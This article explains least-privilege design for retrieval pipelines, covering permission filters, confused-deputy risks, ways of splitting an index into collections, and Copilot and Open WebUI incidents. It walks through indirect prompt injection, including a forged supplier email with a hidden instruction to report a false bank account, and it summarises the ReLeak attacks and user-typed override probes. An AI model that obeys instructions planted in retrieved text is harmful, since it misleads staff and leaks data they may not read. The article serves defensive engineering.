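# Least-privilege access in retrieval pipelines: limiting collections, service accounts and the text that reaches the model

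## How a retrieval pipeline works and the two failures to prevent

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers from what it learned in training and from its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it along with the question. Training data doesn't include last week's news and shouldn't include a company's payroll, so an assistant that answers questions about a firm's own affairs depends on the context. A retrieval pipeline is software that searches stored documents for text relevant to the question and adds the best matches to the context. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) gave the technique its name, usually shortened to RAG, and described a system that searched an index of Wikipedia.

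Unlike Wikipedia, a firm's files are not open to everyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes RAG as the architecture of nearly every enterprise deployment. Least privilege, an old rule of computer security, means that each search in a retrieval pipeline can reach only what its user and task need.

A hypothetical firm has finance, engineering and legal departments, whose staff all share one assistant. The assistant searches 50,000 passages from the departments' files and from a shared mailbox, which suppliers and customers write to and staff in every department read. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built much the same firm as a test bed, without the mailbox. They used 300 synthetic documents for the access tests and up to 50,000 passages for a test of scale. They treated each department as a tenant,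 meaning a customer or department whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system.

Two things can go wrong at this firm. A user can receive text they aren't authorized to read, or the model can follow an attacker's instruction in the text it reads.

### One question, from document to answer

The work starts before anyone asks anything. The pipeline cuts each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, warn that an oversized chunk buries its main point and an undersized one breaks up the sense. A second neural network, the embedding model, then converts each chunk into an embedding: a vector, or long list of numbers, such that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The pipeline files text and vector together in a collection, a named group of chunks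 that it searches as a unit. (Vendors also sell the same thing as an index, a namespace or a knowledge base.)

Now an engineer asks the assistant what the firm pays its senior engineers. The embedding model converts the question into a vector q, and the search compares q with the vector d of each chunk. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A score near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so with a decent embedding model, the question and chunk are about the same thing. The search returns the k chunks with the highest scores, where k is a small number the builder picks, such as 5. Many pipelines then run a reranker, another model that compares the question with each of these chunks more closely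 and reorders the list.

The pipeline combines the surviving chunks, the developer's standing instructions and the engineer's question into a prompt, from which the model writes its answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages and treats this step as a separate stage called context assembly. The separation makes sense because this is the last chance for ordinary code to remove a chunk before the model reads it.

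### The condition for secure retrieval

Suppose the engineering department's hiring guide scores 0.64 against the engineer's question and a page of finance's payroll scores 0.82. The payroll page correctly ranks first on relevance, because it answers the question, but the formula doesn't take into account who is asking. Arceo and Narsing stress that embeddings are not the cause, since keyword search and hybrids of the two also rank by relevance without checking authorisation. In their tests, an unfiltered search returned another tenant's text on 98 to 100% of attempts. Improving the ranking doesn't help, because it makes the search find the payroll page more reliably.

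They write the missing requirement as a condition on what a search over the documents D may return to user u for query q:

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

Here θ is a relevance threshold, and P is the firm's policy, which gives permit or deny for each pair of user and document. A document must pass both tests, so a denied document is excluded however relevant it is. (A top-k search has no fixed θ; the score of the k-th chunk serves as the threshold.) A permission filter enforces P by removing chunks the user may not read, regardless of their content. With the filter on, the payroll page is removed and the engineer gets the hiring guide.

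Even a correct P has limits. It applies to one document at a time, but Mu and colleagues note that a capable model can piece together sensitive information from fragments that are each harmless. P also depends on the user but not the task. It allows the finance director to read the whole payroll, even when the question is about the travel policy. Keeping the payroll out of that search requires an additional restriction.

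### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*, reproduce the page that lists their eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under least privilege, every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that accidents and errors do less damage in a program with fewer rights. Having fewer privileged programs also leaves fewer to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

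Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults matters nearly as much for retrieval. It denies access unless permission has been granted. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to keep someone out, who notices quickly, while a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed in normal use. If a chunk arrives with no record of who may read it, the safe default is to let nobody read it until someone grants access.

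The example firm's pipeline is initially far from this ideal. It reads documents under a service account, which is an identity for software rather than a person. The account can read all 50,000 chunks because the assistant serves all three departments.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what such an arrangement led to at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it the right to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's right to write there but not the user's, so it allowed the write, and the billing information was lost. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves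 two masters", with some authority from each, and had no way to specify which authority to use for each job.

A program with broad rights is thus a confused deputy when someone without those rights gets it to use them. The assistant fits this description because the engineer cannot open the payroll but the service account can, and the document store checks only the service account. Hardy also observed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff added the extra right. Similarly, a pipeline that finance built for its own use can go wrong when engineering gets a login, even if no code changes.

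### Instructions planted in retrieved text

Suppose an outsider emails the shared mailbox. The message looks like a supplier's routine payment notice, but it also contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any assistant reading it to give the account number below as the supplier's confirmed bank details. The pipeline chunks and embeds the message along with everything else. A week later, a finance clerk asks which account the supplier uses. The message ranks near the top of the results because it is about the supplier's bank details, so the model reads it.

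Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker with no authority over the application and no direct access to it puts instructions in material that the model will later read. Greshake and colleagues described passive delivery, where the attacker plants text for a search to find, and active delivery, such as sending an email. They also found that instructions invisible to the person viewing a web page still affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page.

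Prompt injection works because instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts it with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker smuggles database commands into, for example, a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data separately to the database engine, which handles them differently. A language model, however, only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that defences against prompt injection will never be as thorough as those against SQL injection.

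The attacker must still meet two conditions, which Mu and colleagues describe for planted text in general. The text must resemble the query closely enough to reach the top k, and it must then override what the model would otherwise have said. Exposure means that a hostile chunk reaches the context, and a hijack means that the model then carries out the chunk's instruction. Anyone measuring a defence should count the two separately, because a defence can reduce one without changing the other. Most research on attacks also involves planting. In 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, the attacker begins by putting hostile content in the store, though often this is a false claim and not an instruction.

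### What each control misses

The permission filter correctly lets the supplier's message through because the clerk may read the mailbox, so P gives permit. The filter controls who may read a chunk, but the outsider only needed to be able to write one. Mu and colleagues make the same point about documents of low classification, arguing that an attacker without high privileges can plant instructions there and still induce the model to do more than it should. The filter doesn't stop the hijack, but it limits the damage by excluding any text the clerk isn't allowed to read from the hijacked model's context.

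A content screen checks what a retrieved chunk says and drops or edits it before the model reads it. On the payroll page, it finds names and numbers but no instruction to catch. The page is genuine and is the right answer for the finance director; the problem is that the person asking should not see it. A screen could strip out salary figures for staff who may not see them, and Mu and colleagues describe a design that removes sensitive details this way. But such a screen has to look up the user's permissions, which makes it a permission filter that works on phrases instead of chunks.

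Xu and colleagues also conclude that detecting injections, or training the model to behave well, does not by itself prevent anyone from extracting private knowledge, so a pipeline needs access control too. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated an insurance assistant to compare what each defence stops. In the simulation, the model's own training, plus classifiers on its input and output, stops none of the unauthorised retrievals, while document-level access control cuts them to 2%. With the training and classifiers in place, 42% of indirect injection attacks still succeed, and access control does not reduce that figure. It falls to 4.2% only with a quarantined second model that reads untrusted text and holds no permissions. Darapaneni and colleagues chose all the underlying detection rates, including the zeros, so the simulation illustrates the argument of the last two paragraphs but is not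 evidence of how real products perform.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not an access control

The cheapest fix on offer is a sentence in the developer's instructions: do not reveal salaries. In a quick demonstration it may well work.

The trouble is that it acts too late. By the time the model reads the rule, the payroll page is in the context beside it, and all that stands between the page and the engineer is the model's tendency to comply. The engineer can claim to work in finance, or ask for the page in French. Arceo and Narsing design for the worst case, in which the model may leak any context it receives, and so they put the check before context assembly. With their filter on, they tried 90 prompts in which a user attempts to talk the system into releasing another tenant's data, by posing as someone else or overriding its instructions, for example. None succeeded, because nothing a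 user types changes what the filter removes. (These were attacks typed by the user, so the result has no bearing on instructions planted in documents.)

The rule is also poorly designed because it works by exclusion, the approach that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. Bonuses, job offers and redundancy terms are not salaries, so whoever writes the rule has to think of each of them. The rule also applies to every user, so to the extent that it works, it blocks the finance director too. A developer could add the user's job title to the prompt, but payroll security would then depend on how the model weighs one sentence against another. The rule will not stay private either. Darapaneni and colleagues expect that anyone who tries hard enough will read the developer's instructions, and conclude that nothing critical to security should depend on keeping them secret.

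Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that checking access before text reaches the context leaves one gap, because the filter controls what the pipeline fetches but not what the model learned in training. A firm that trains its own model further on payroll files bypasses its own filter. Darapaneni and colleagues' policy for such systems forbids such training on personal data by default.

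## Listing who may read and who may write each source

The permission filter enforces whatever policy the firm gives it, so someone first has to find out what that policy is. A table with one row per source will do. For the example firm, an honest first attempt might look like this:

| Source | Owner | Sensitivity | Who may read | Who can write | Where the permissions sit | Does the assistant need it? |
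|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Finance director | High | Finance director, payroll clerks | Payroll clerks | Named people on the folder | For payroll questions only |
| Supplier records | Accounts manager | Medium | Finance | Finance clerks | Finance group on the site | Yes |
| Travel policy | Finance director | Low | All staff | Finance director | All-staff group on the file | Yes |
| Engineering documents | Head of engineering | Medium | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering group on the site | Yes |
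| Contracts | Head of legal | High | Legal | Legal, and the other parties who draft the text | A separate list on each folder | Signed contracts only |
| Shared mailbox | Nobody | Mixed | All staff | Anyone who has the address | Mailbox membership | Yes, for supplier and customer queries |
| Old office-move site | Left the firm | Unknown | Everyone | Everyone | A link that opens for anyone | No |

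The owner can say whether the list of readers is right, so the two rows without an owner need attention first. Whoever builds the filter needs the permissions column, because the pipeline will have to copy those permissions into its index or look them up at the source. A list of named people is easy to copy, but a document that opens for anyone with the link has no such list.

The last column gives the most protection for the least work. Nobody needs the assistant to search the office-move site, so the builder leaves it out of the index. A fault in a later control then can't leak the site's contents through the assistant.

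### Why the write column matters

All staff may read both the travel policy and the mailbox, so a table with only a read column would show no difference between them. A write column would show that one person writes the travel policy and that anyone in the world can write to the mailbox, which is how the forged payment notice got in.

Attacks by this route have worked on real products. On December 3, 2026, the security firm Cato AI Labs disclosed three such attacks, together called ReLeak, against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's Microsoft email and files. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that each began with an email containing hidden instructions, which the victim never had to open. All three got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection and could extract confidential data. Microsoft has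 patched them, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

An attacker may not need an instruction. Suppose the outsider's email falsely states that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. A content screen looking for commands finds none, and when the clerk asks for the supplier's account, the assistant reports the false number from the latest message. The supplier records also hold the account number, and the table shows that only finance clerks can write to them. For questions about bank details, the builder can make the assistant search only those records.

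A folder's permissions may not identify everyone whose writing ends up in it. Only the firm's lawyers can save files to the contracts folder, but the other side's lawyers drafted much of the text. The write column should therefore name everyone who wrote the text, including people whose documents a colleague uploads.

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) describes a new setting that keeps emails from external or untrusted domains out of the material Copilot draws on. The public preview began in June 2026, with general release due in June 2027. The setting is off by default, according to Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, so Copilot uses outsiders' emails until an administrator turns it on. At the example firm, it would exclude the forged payment notice but also every genuine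 message from a supplier, and those messages are the reason for searching the mailbox. The alternative is to keep outsiders' text in the index but separate from the rest.

### Oversharing

The read column often includes far more people than a file's author had in mind, which is called oversharing. Microsoft lists it among the most common risks for organisations deploying Copilot.

A sketch posted on TikTok on December 1, 2026 shows what it looks like. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, an article for Fortune, retells it: an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. Brenda is fictional. But Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security startup Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen many cases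 in which AI agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had it. (Zenity sells monitoring for such agents, so it has an interest in the answer.)

No access control fails in a case like Brenda's, because Copilot returns only what the user already has permission to view, and she had permission. The assistant isn't a confused deputy either, since it uses no rights that the user lacks. At the example firm, the same file could have sat on the office-move site for years, open to every engineer but unread, because none of them knew it was there and finding it would have meant hours of clicking through disused folders. The assistant removes that effort. Bargury argues that companies built their permission systems for people, who would be deterred by enough effort, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

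Oversharing builds up through ordinary convenience and goes uncorrected because people rarely complain about having too much access. Microsoft notes that some people would rather share files with large groups than with individuals, and that users may then blame Copilot for exposing files they did not know they could open. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls that when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, its customers' permissions were "an unmanaged jungle" and they relied on obscurity for security.

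Many firms are deploying assistants while these errors remain in place. Syskit, which sells tools for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 43% of respondents said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions and oversharing beforehand.

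CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, published in July 2026, reports that 66% of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot deployments because they feared exposing confidential files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system of shared document sites. The survey covered 279 IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers at organisations using Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States. This is also a vendor's survey, as CoreView sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions.

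The 66% figure measures worry rather than actual leaks. Among organisations that delayed deployment, 48% were highly concerned about anonymous sharing links, compared with 14% of those that deployed. Worried firms may hold back, or the firms that went ahead may have already dealt with their links, but the survey doesn't show which. Its more useful finding may be that 63% of organisations put off or limit reviews of user access because they take too long, which would explain the state of the permissions.

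### Sensitivity labels and the fault of February 2026

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as Confidential, attached to a file or email. Labels seem to be a quick way to both fill in the sensitivity column and enforce it, because a firm using Copilot can write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a given label.

In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, although customers had policies in place to block it. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on January 21, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on February 3, and a fix was on its way to customers by February 10. The article questions how Microsoft tests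 its software, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential email.

In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this defence beside the point, because the question was whether the AI was authorised. Copilot did not violate the table's read column, since the messages were in the users' own folders. It violated the last column, because the firms had decided that the assistant should not use these emails. They relied on a label and one piece of code to enforce that decision.

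Labels have gaps even when the code works. The simplest is that nobody has written the rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns of files labelled Highly Confidential in firms where no Copilot rule refers to that label. Microsoft documents several more:

- Files do not inherit the label of the site that holds them.
- Copilot cannot read labels that another organisation applied.
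- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data that it pulls in from outside systems through connectors.

According to Microsoft's guidance on these policies, a blocked file can still appear as a link in the answer. Brenda could learn a good deal from the title alone if the file were called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share".

A label protects a file only if a program reads the label and acts on it. If that step fails, or if the file has no label and no rule covers unlabelled files, the text goes through. Saltzer and Schroeder advised against this kind of design, which allows access unless something excludes it. A firm can strengthen a label by having it encrypt the file and withhold the right to copy text, in which case Copilot will not summarise the file for users who lack that right. But it is safer to keep material the assistant never needs out of the index, because its protection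 then does not depend on a label.

The article on the February fault recommends supplementing the label rule with a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. This is good advice for files, but it would not have helped with these emails because they were not in SharePoint.

### Cleaning up first or starting with a short list

Once the table is filled in, the firm can either correct permissions at every source before launching the assistant, or launch with a few approved sources and add others as it checks them.

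Correcting permissions first fixes the underlying fault. Any employee with a browser can open the old office-move site, whether or not the firm has an assistant, and a corrected permission protects the file from unauthorised access through the browser or the assistant. The permission filter also relies on these permissions, so any error left at the source carries over into the search. But corrections take time. Some organisations put reviews off, and CoreView found that 46% of organisations struggle to get employees to complete them. A firm that waits until every permission is correct may wait indefinitely, while staff keep creating new links.

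A short list of approved sources takes days to compile, and omissions are safe because a source that everyone forgot stays out. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a product that limits company-wide search and Copilot to up to 100 approved sites. In its example, the owner of a company's budgeting site never set proper permissions because few people knew about it. A marketing specialist asks Copilot about budgets and gets information from the site. When the administrator leaves the site off the approved list, the same question no longer returns anything from it.

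The example also shows a weakness of the approach, which leaves the budgeting site's permissions as wrong as before. Users can still find files they have recently opened or that colleagues have shared with them directly. Approving a hub site, which groups related sites, also admits all its associated sites without counting them towards the limit. For example, a human resources hub with eight associated sites uses one place on the list but opens nine sites to search. Copilot may also give poorer answers because it has less to search.

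Microsoft is withdrawing this product, blocking new use after July 31, 2026 and ending the service on January 31, 2027 (Microsoft, 2026). It will not transfer customers' settings, so content that the list kept out may become findable again unless an administrator acts. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* explains the recommended replacement, the site-hiding setting from the advice on labels. An administrator hides risky sites from Copilot and company-wide search while someone reviews their permissions. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change can take over a week to reach the search.

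Microsoft has improved the replacement. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) reports that an August update stopped files that a user had just opened from resurfacing when their site was hidden. But the new product leaves sites searchable by default, whereas the old one hid them. Oversharing tends to be worst on the sites that administrators overlook, and those sites are now searchable by anyone whose permissions allow it.

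A firm that builds its own pipeline does not have to accept that default, because its index holds only what the firm puts in. The short list is the better start, provided that the firm checks who can read and write each source before approving it. Without that check, the firm would still overshare, but from fewer sources. Microsoft's deployment plan includes a similar, optional pilot phase with a small group of users and only low-risk content. The example firm could begin with the travel policy, the engineering documents and the supplier records. The mailbox should wait until the firm has controls for text written by outsiders, and payroll until someone has tested the filter. The firm can then clean up the remaining sources one row at a time, making each searchable when its row is complete.

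### Signs that the table is wrong

Some errors are visible in the list itself. An empty owner cell means nobody has confirmed the rest of the row, and "Everyone" in the read column usually means nobody chose the readers. Both are common. Poireault reports that 47% of respondents in the Syskit survey named groups and sites without an owner as a key concern, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone".

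People who are sure they know who has access often can't produce the list quickly. In the same survey, 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a full access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. The example firm can test one row of its table by timing how long it takes to list everyone who can open the payroll. If it takes all afternoon, whoever filled in that cell was probably guessing.

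Other errors show up only in use. Microsoft recommends running searches in different internal roles to confirm, for example, that finance staff cannot reach human resources data and that teams can still reach the projects they share. When an employee complains that the assistant knew something it shouldn't have, the first thing to check is the source's list of readers, before anyone adjusts the model.

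The write column needs a separate check because a reader's search won't show who wrote the text. Someone can take a few dozen random chunks from each source and check who wrote each one. If a source listed as writable only by staff contains a supplier's PDF or a pasted customer email, outsiders belong in its write column too.

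## Limiting which collections a query can reach

Without the office-move site, the example firm's index will eventually hold the other six sources in the table. If the builder puts them all in one collection, every search covers all 50,000 chunks, and the firm relies on the permission filter alone to remove those the user isn't allowed to see. Dividing the index into several collections lets the server make a simpler check first, such as refusing to search payroll for an engineer.

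### Three ways to divide an index

The strictest layout gives each tenant a separate database. Microsoft's *Design patterns for multitenant SaaS applications and Azure AI Search* rates this the most isolated option for its cloud search product, because each tenant gets its own storage and computing capacity. If a bug sends an engineer's question to finance's database, the search exposes finance's text but not legal's. A stolen key to one database opens only that database. But the firm pays for all three databases even when nobody in legal is searching. Search quality benefits because each department's documents compete only with each other for the top k, but a question that spans two departments needs two searches.

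A cheaper layout keeps one database and gives each tenant or source its own collection. Busy tenants can then use capacity that quiet ones leave free, and ranking works as it does with separate databases. A wrong collection name exposes only that collection, but a stolen key can expose far more. An Azure API key, for example, opens every index in a search service, so Microsoft advises against giving one to a tenant.

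The cheapest layout puts all tenants' chunks in one shared collection. Each chunk is tagged with its tenant, and each query filters on that tag. AWS describes a version in which several departments share one knowledge base and a separate service controls access at retrieval time. Administrators can change the access rules in minutes without redeploying code.

When tags separate tenants, one query without its filter exposes every tenant's documents, and nobody may notice because the results look plausible. According to Qdrant's *Configure Multitenancy*, a guide to the company's vector database, a query without the tenant filter still runs, only more slowly. An Azure query, by contrast, has to name an index, so a programmer who forgets it gets an error.

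The database may also be unable to restrict access within a collection. Zilliz's *Implement Multi-tenancy* describes another vector database, which offers role-based access control for databases and collections but not for the divisions inside a collection. If tags separate the documents in such a collection, only the pipeline's own code keeps an engineer from retrieving payroll documents.

Sharing a collection can distort keyword search too. Keyword ranking gives more weight to rare words, and by default it counts rarity across all tenants. "Indemnity" hardly ever appears in engineering's files, so it ought to count for a lot in an engineer's search, but legal's contracts make it look common. Qdrant added a setting in version 1.19.0 that limits the count to one tenant's documents. (Shared statistics can also leak hints about other tenants' text.)

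Vector search does not have this problem. In a small test with artificial embeddings, Arceo and Narsing compared a filtered shared collection with one index per tenant, and both always ranked the right document first. The shared collection had higher precision (the share of returned chunks that are relevant), at 0.433 against 0.200, probably because the filter left fewer chunks to count. The timing of the filter matters more at scale. When it ran only after the search, recall fell to 0.002 at 50,000 chunks.

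### Documents with several groups of readers

All staff may read the travel policy, so separate collections for the three departments would store it three times. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, measure this duplication as storage amplification, the number of stored vectors divided by the number in the original data. If all three departments may read 5,000 of the firm's 50,000 chunks, the index holds 45,000 + 3 × 5,000 = 60,000 vectors, an amplification of 1.2.

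The storage this requires is manageable, but it grows when a firm has many roles with overlapping permissions. In experiments reported in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single index. One index per user took more than 50 times the storage of one index per role, and sped up queries by less than a factor of two.

The builder can avoid copies by grouping chunks by their exact set of readers. Each chunk is then stored once, and a search covers every group that the user may read. But r roles can produce 2ʳ − 1 groups, which is 7 for three departments and 1,023 for ten. Han and colleagues start from these groups, then copy some and merge others to stay within a storage limit. Zhong and colleagues make a similar compromise, and their queries ran up to six times faster than on a filtered shared index, with 1.4 times the storage. A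 merged group still needs a permission filter because it contains chunks that some of its users may not read. When a user may read most of the data, Han and colleagues find that one shared index with a filter is more efficient.

Grouping by readers alone would put the travel policy and the mailbox together, so the builder should also separate sources whose writers differ.

### How many collections current products allow

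Vendors cap these numbers, usually by price plan. The figures in the table come from documentation by Microsoft, Zilliz, Pinecone (*Object limits*) and Chroma, except for the Amazon Bedrock row, which comes from a personal site, Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*.

| Product | Separate databases | Separate collections |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Search | 6 to 16 services per region on most paid plans, more on request | 15 indexes on Basic, 50 on S1, 200 on S2 and S3, 3,000 on S3 High Density |
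| Zilliz Cloud | 1,024, on dedicated plans only | 5 on the free plan, 100 on serverless, up to 16,384 on dedicated |
| Pinecone | 5 to 200 indexes per project | 100 to 100,000 namespaces per index |
| Chroma Cloud | – | 1,000,000 |
| Amazon Bedrock | – | 100 customer-managed knowledge bases per account and region; 10,000 managed ones by default |

Resource use often limits the number of collections before the cap does. Qdrant sets no maximum, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a collection for each user or document an antipattern, because every collection uses extra resources. Weaviate's *Scaling limits with collections* suggests that anyone creating more than 20 consider its multi-tenancy feature instead, which gives each tenant a separate vector index inside one collection. Tags scale to the most tenants, and Zilliz supports millions that way.

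Six collections in one database suit the example firm, because they fit even Azure's Basic plan and the database itself can block access to any of them. A software company with 50,000 customers would do better with a namespace for each customer, plus separate databases for the few whose contracts or regulators require one.

### Building the list of allowed collections

Dividing the index achieves nothing if any caller can name any collection. Microsoft warns that the index name in a request "isn't an authorization boundary" and recommends that a trusted application layer work out the index from the user's verified login. For a pipeline with several collections, the server does the following on each request:

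1. It takes the user's identity from the login it has verified and ignores any identity written in the request.
2. It looks up which collections the user's groups may read.
3. It removes those that the current task doesn't need.
4. It gives the model the remaining names, and the model chooses which to search.
5. It checks the model's choice against the list before running the search, and refuses any other name.

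In pseudocode:

```
function allowed(user, task):
    readable = collections that any of the user's groups may read
    needed   = NEEDED_FOR[task]        # an unknown task needs nothing
    return readable ∩ needed

function search(session, query, names):    # names: from model or client
    permitted = allowed(session.user, session.task)
    if names is empty or any name is not in permitted:
        log the request and refuse
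    return merge(top k chunks from each named collection)
```

When the finance director asks about train fares, the third step limits the list to the travel policy, which keeps payroll out of the search. The best source for the task is the part of the application the person is using, such as a travel-claims page. A general chat box has no such page, so the builder might use a small model to guess the task from the question. A wrong guess can spoil an answer, but it can't open a collection the user isn't allowed to read, because the task can only remove collections from the list.

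The final check is necessary even though the model was given only permitted names, because anything in its context can influence its choice. If a planted email contains an instruction to search payroll, the model may choose payroll. Without the check, that search would run with the service account's full rights, and the pipeline would again be a confused deputy. The check limits a hijacked model at this step to searching another collection on the list.

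Collection names sent by the client need the same treatment because users can edit a request before sending it. Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform, checked ownership only for collection names that matched two patterns and allowed all others, according to *CVE-2026-44557* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. This left open a system collection listing the ID, name and description of every knowledge base on the server.

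The private knowledge bases fell outside the patterns too. Tenable's *Open WebUI Multiple Vulnerabilities* reports that any logged-in user who knew a knowledge base's ID could read its contents through the search interface, although the product's main interface for knowledge bases refused the same user. The IDs were long random strings that are hard to guess, but a user could have found them in the system collection. The developers fixed the listing in version 0.9.0 and the reading fault in 0.9.5. The pseudocode lists the collections to allow, rather than the ones to protect as the developers' check did, so it blocks any kind of collection its programmer didn't anticipate.

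Write access also needs a list of allowed collections, which should come from the table's write column. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes how Open WebUI's tool for importing web pages accepted a collection name from the user without checking whether the user had permission to write to it. By default, the tool deleted the existing collection before saving the new page. At the example firm, a similar fault would let an engineer replace the supplier records, which finance relies on for bank details.

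Every other route to the text needs the same check. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a shared memory store for AI agents that let callers search for records or fetch one directly by its ID. All 164 attempts to fetch a record from outside the caller's permitted scope succeeded, because the fetch code checked only the tenant. Giving each agent its own identity did not help. The system correctly identified the calling agent but still returned a record that the agent's trust level should have blocked.

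### Searching several collections and merging the results

Answering a finance clerk's question about a late delivery might require both the supplier records and the mailbox. The server then searches each and must merge the two ranked lists.

This is easy if both collections use the same embedding model, because their cosine scores are then on the same scale. The server takes the top k chunks from each collection, sorts them together by score and keeps the best k, as Zhong and colleagues do. Nothing is lost by searching separately: a chunk that belongs in the overall top k must also be in the top k of its own collection. (Large databases use approximate search, which can miss a few chunks in either arrangement.)

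Scores from different embedding models are not comparable, and neither are keyword scores based on different collections' word counts. A popular workaround is reciprocal rank fusion, from a 2009 paper by Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher cited in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026). It uses ranks instead of scores, giving a chunk 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears in. This works well for combining keyword and vector rankings of the same documents, because a chunk near the top of both lists gets points from each. But separate collections share no chunks, so the top chunk from each gets 1/61 of a point, however poor a match it is. If the clerk's search also covered the travel policy, a paragraph on hotel bookings would tie for first place.

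A reranker avoids this by scoring every candidate against the question on one scale. In *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing* (Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), each source supplies its top 50 chunks and a reranker picks the best 15 overall. The reranker has more chunks to score as the number of sources grows. On general-knowledge questions with ten sources, reranking took 6.27 seconds, about 63% of the total response time.

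Dhasade and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network, the router, to predict which sources would be useful for each question. It chose about two of the ten on average and cut reranking to 1.21 seconds. With the router, the language model answered 76.1% of questions correctly, against 77.1% when the pipeline searched everything. Searching the same number of randomly chosen sources gave 71.7%, which was worse than the 73.4% with no retrieval. Leaving out irrelevant collections lowered accuracy only slightly, which is encouraging for a firm that wants to leave them out for security.

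The router predicts only relevance, though, so it isn't an access control. Dhasade and colleagues assume that all the sources are known and trusted. They don't address users who may read only some of them. A firm can use such a router safely by letting it choose only from the server's list, as the model does in the procedure above.

### Arceo and Narsing's two-by-two experiment

In their access tests, Arceo and Narsing gave each of the three synthetic departments 100 documents, on topics that overlapped to a controlled degree. They varied gating and orchestration. Gating is their term for checking the user's permissions, first on the collection and then on each chunk. Orchestration refers to which computer runs the loop in which the model requests a search, receives the results and continues. In client-side orchestration, an application under the user's control runs that loop, and in server-side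 orchestration the firm's server does.

Each of the four combinations was tested with 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user searching for engineering documents, and 90 injection probes, in which a user tries to persuade the system to release another tenant's data. Response times were measured on 300 legitimate queries.

| Orchestration | Search | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time |
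|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Ungated | 98–100% | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | Gated | 0 | 0 | 3.4 s |
| Server | Ungated | 98–100% | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | Gated | 0 | 0 | 6.4 s |

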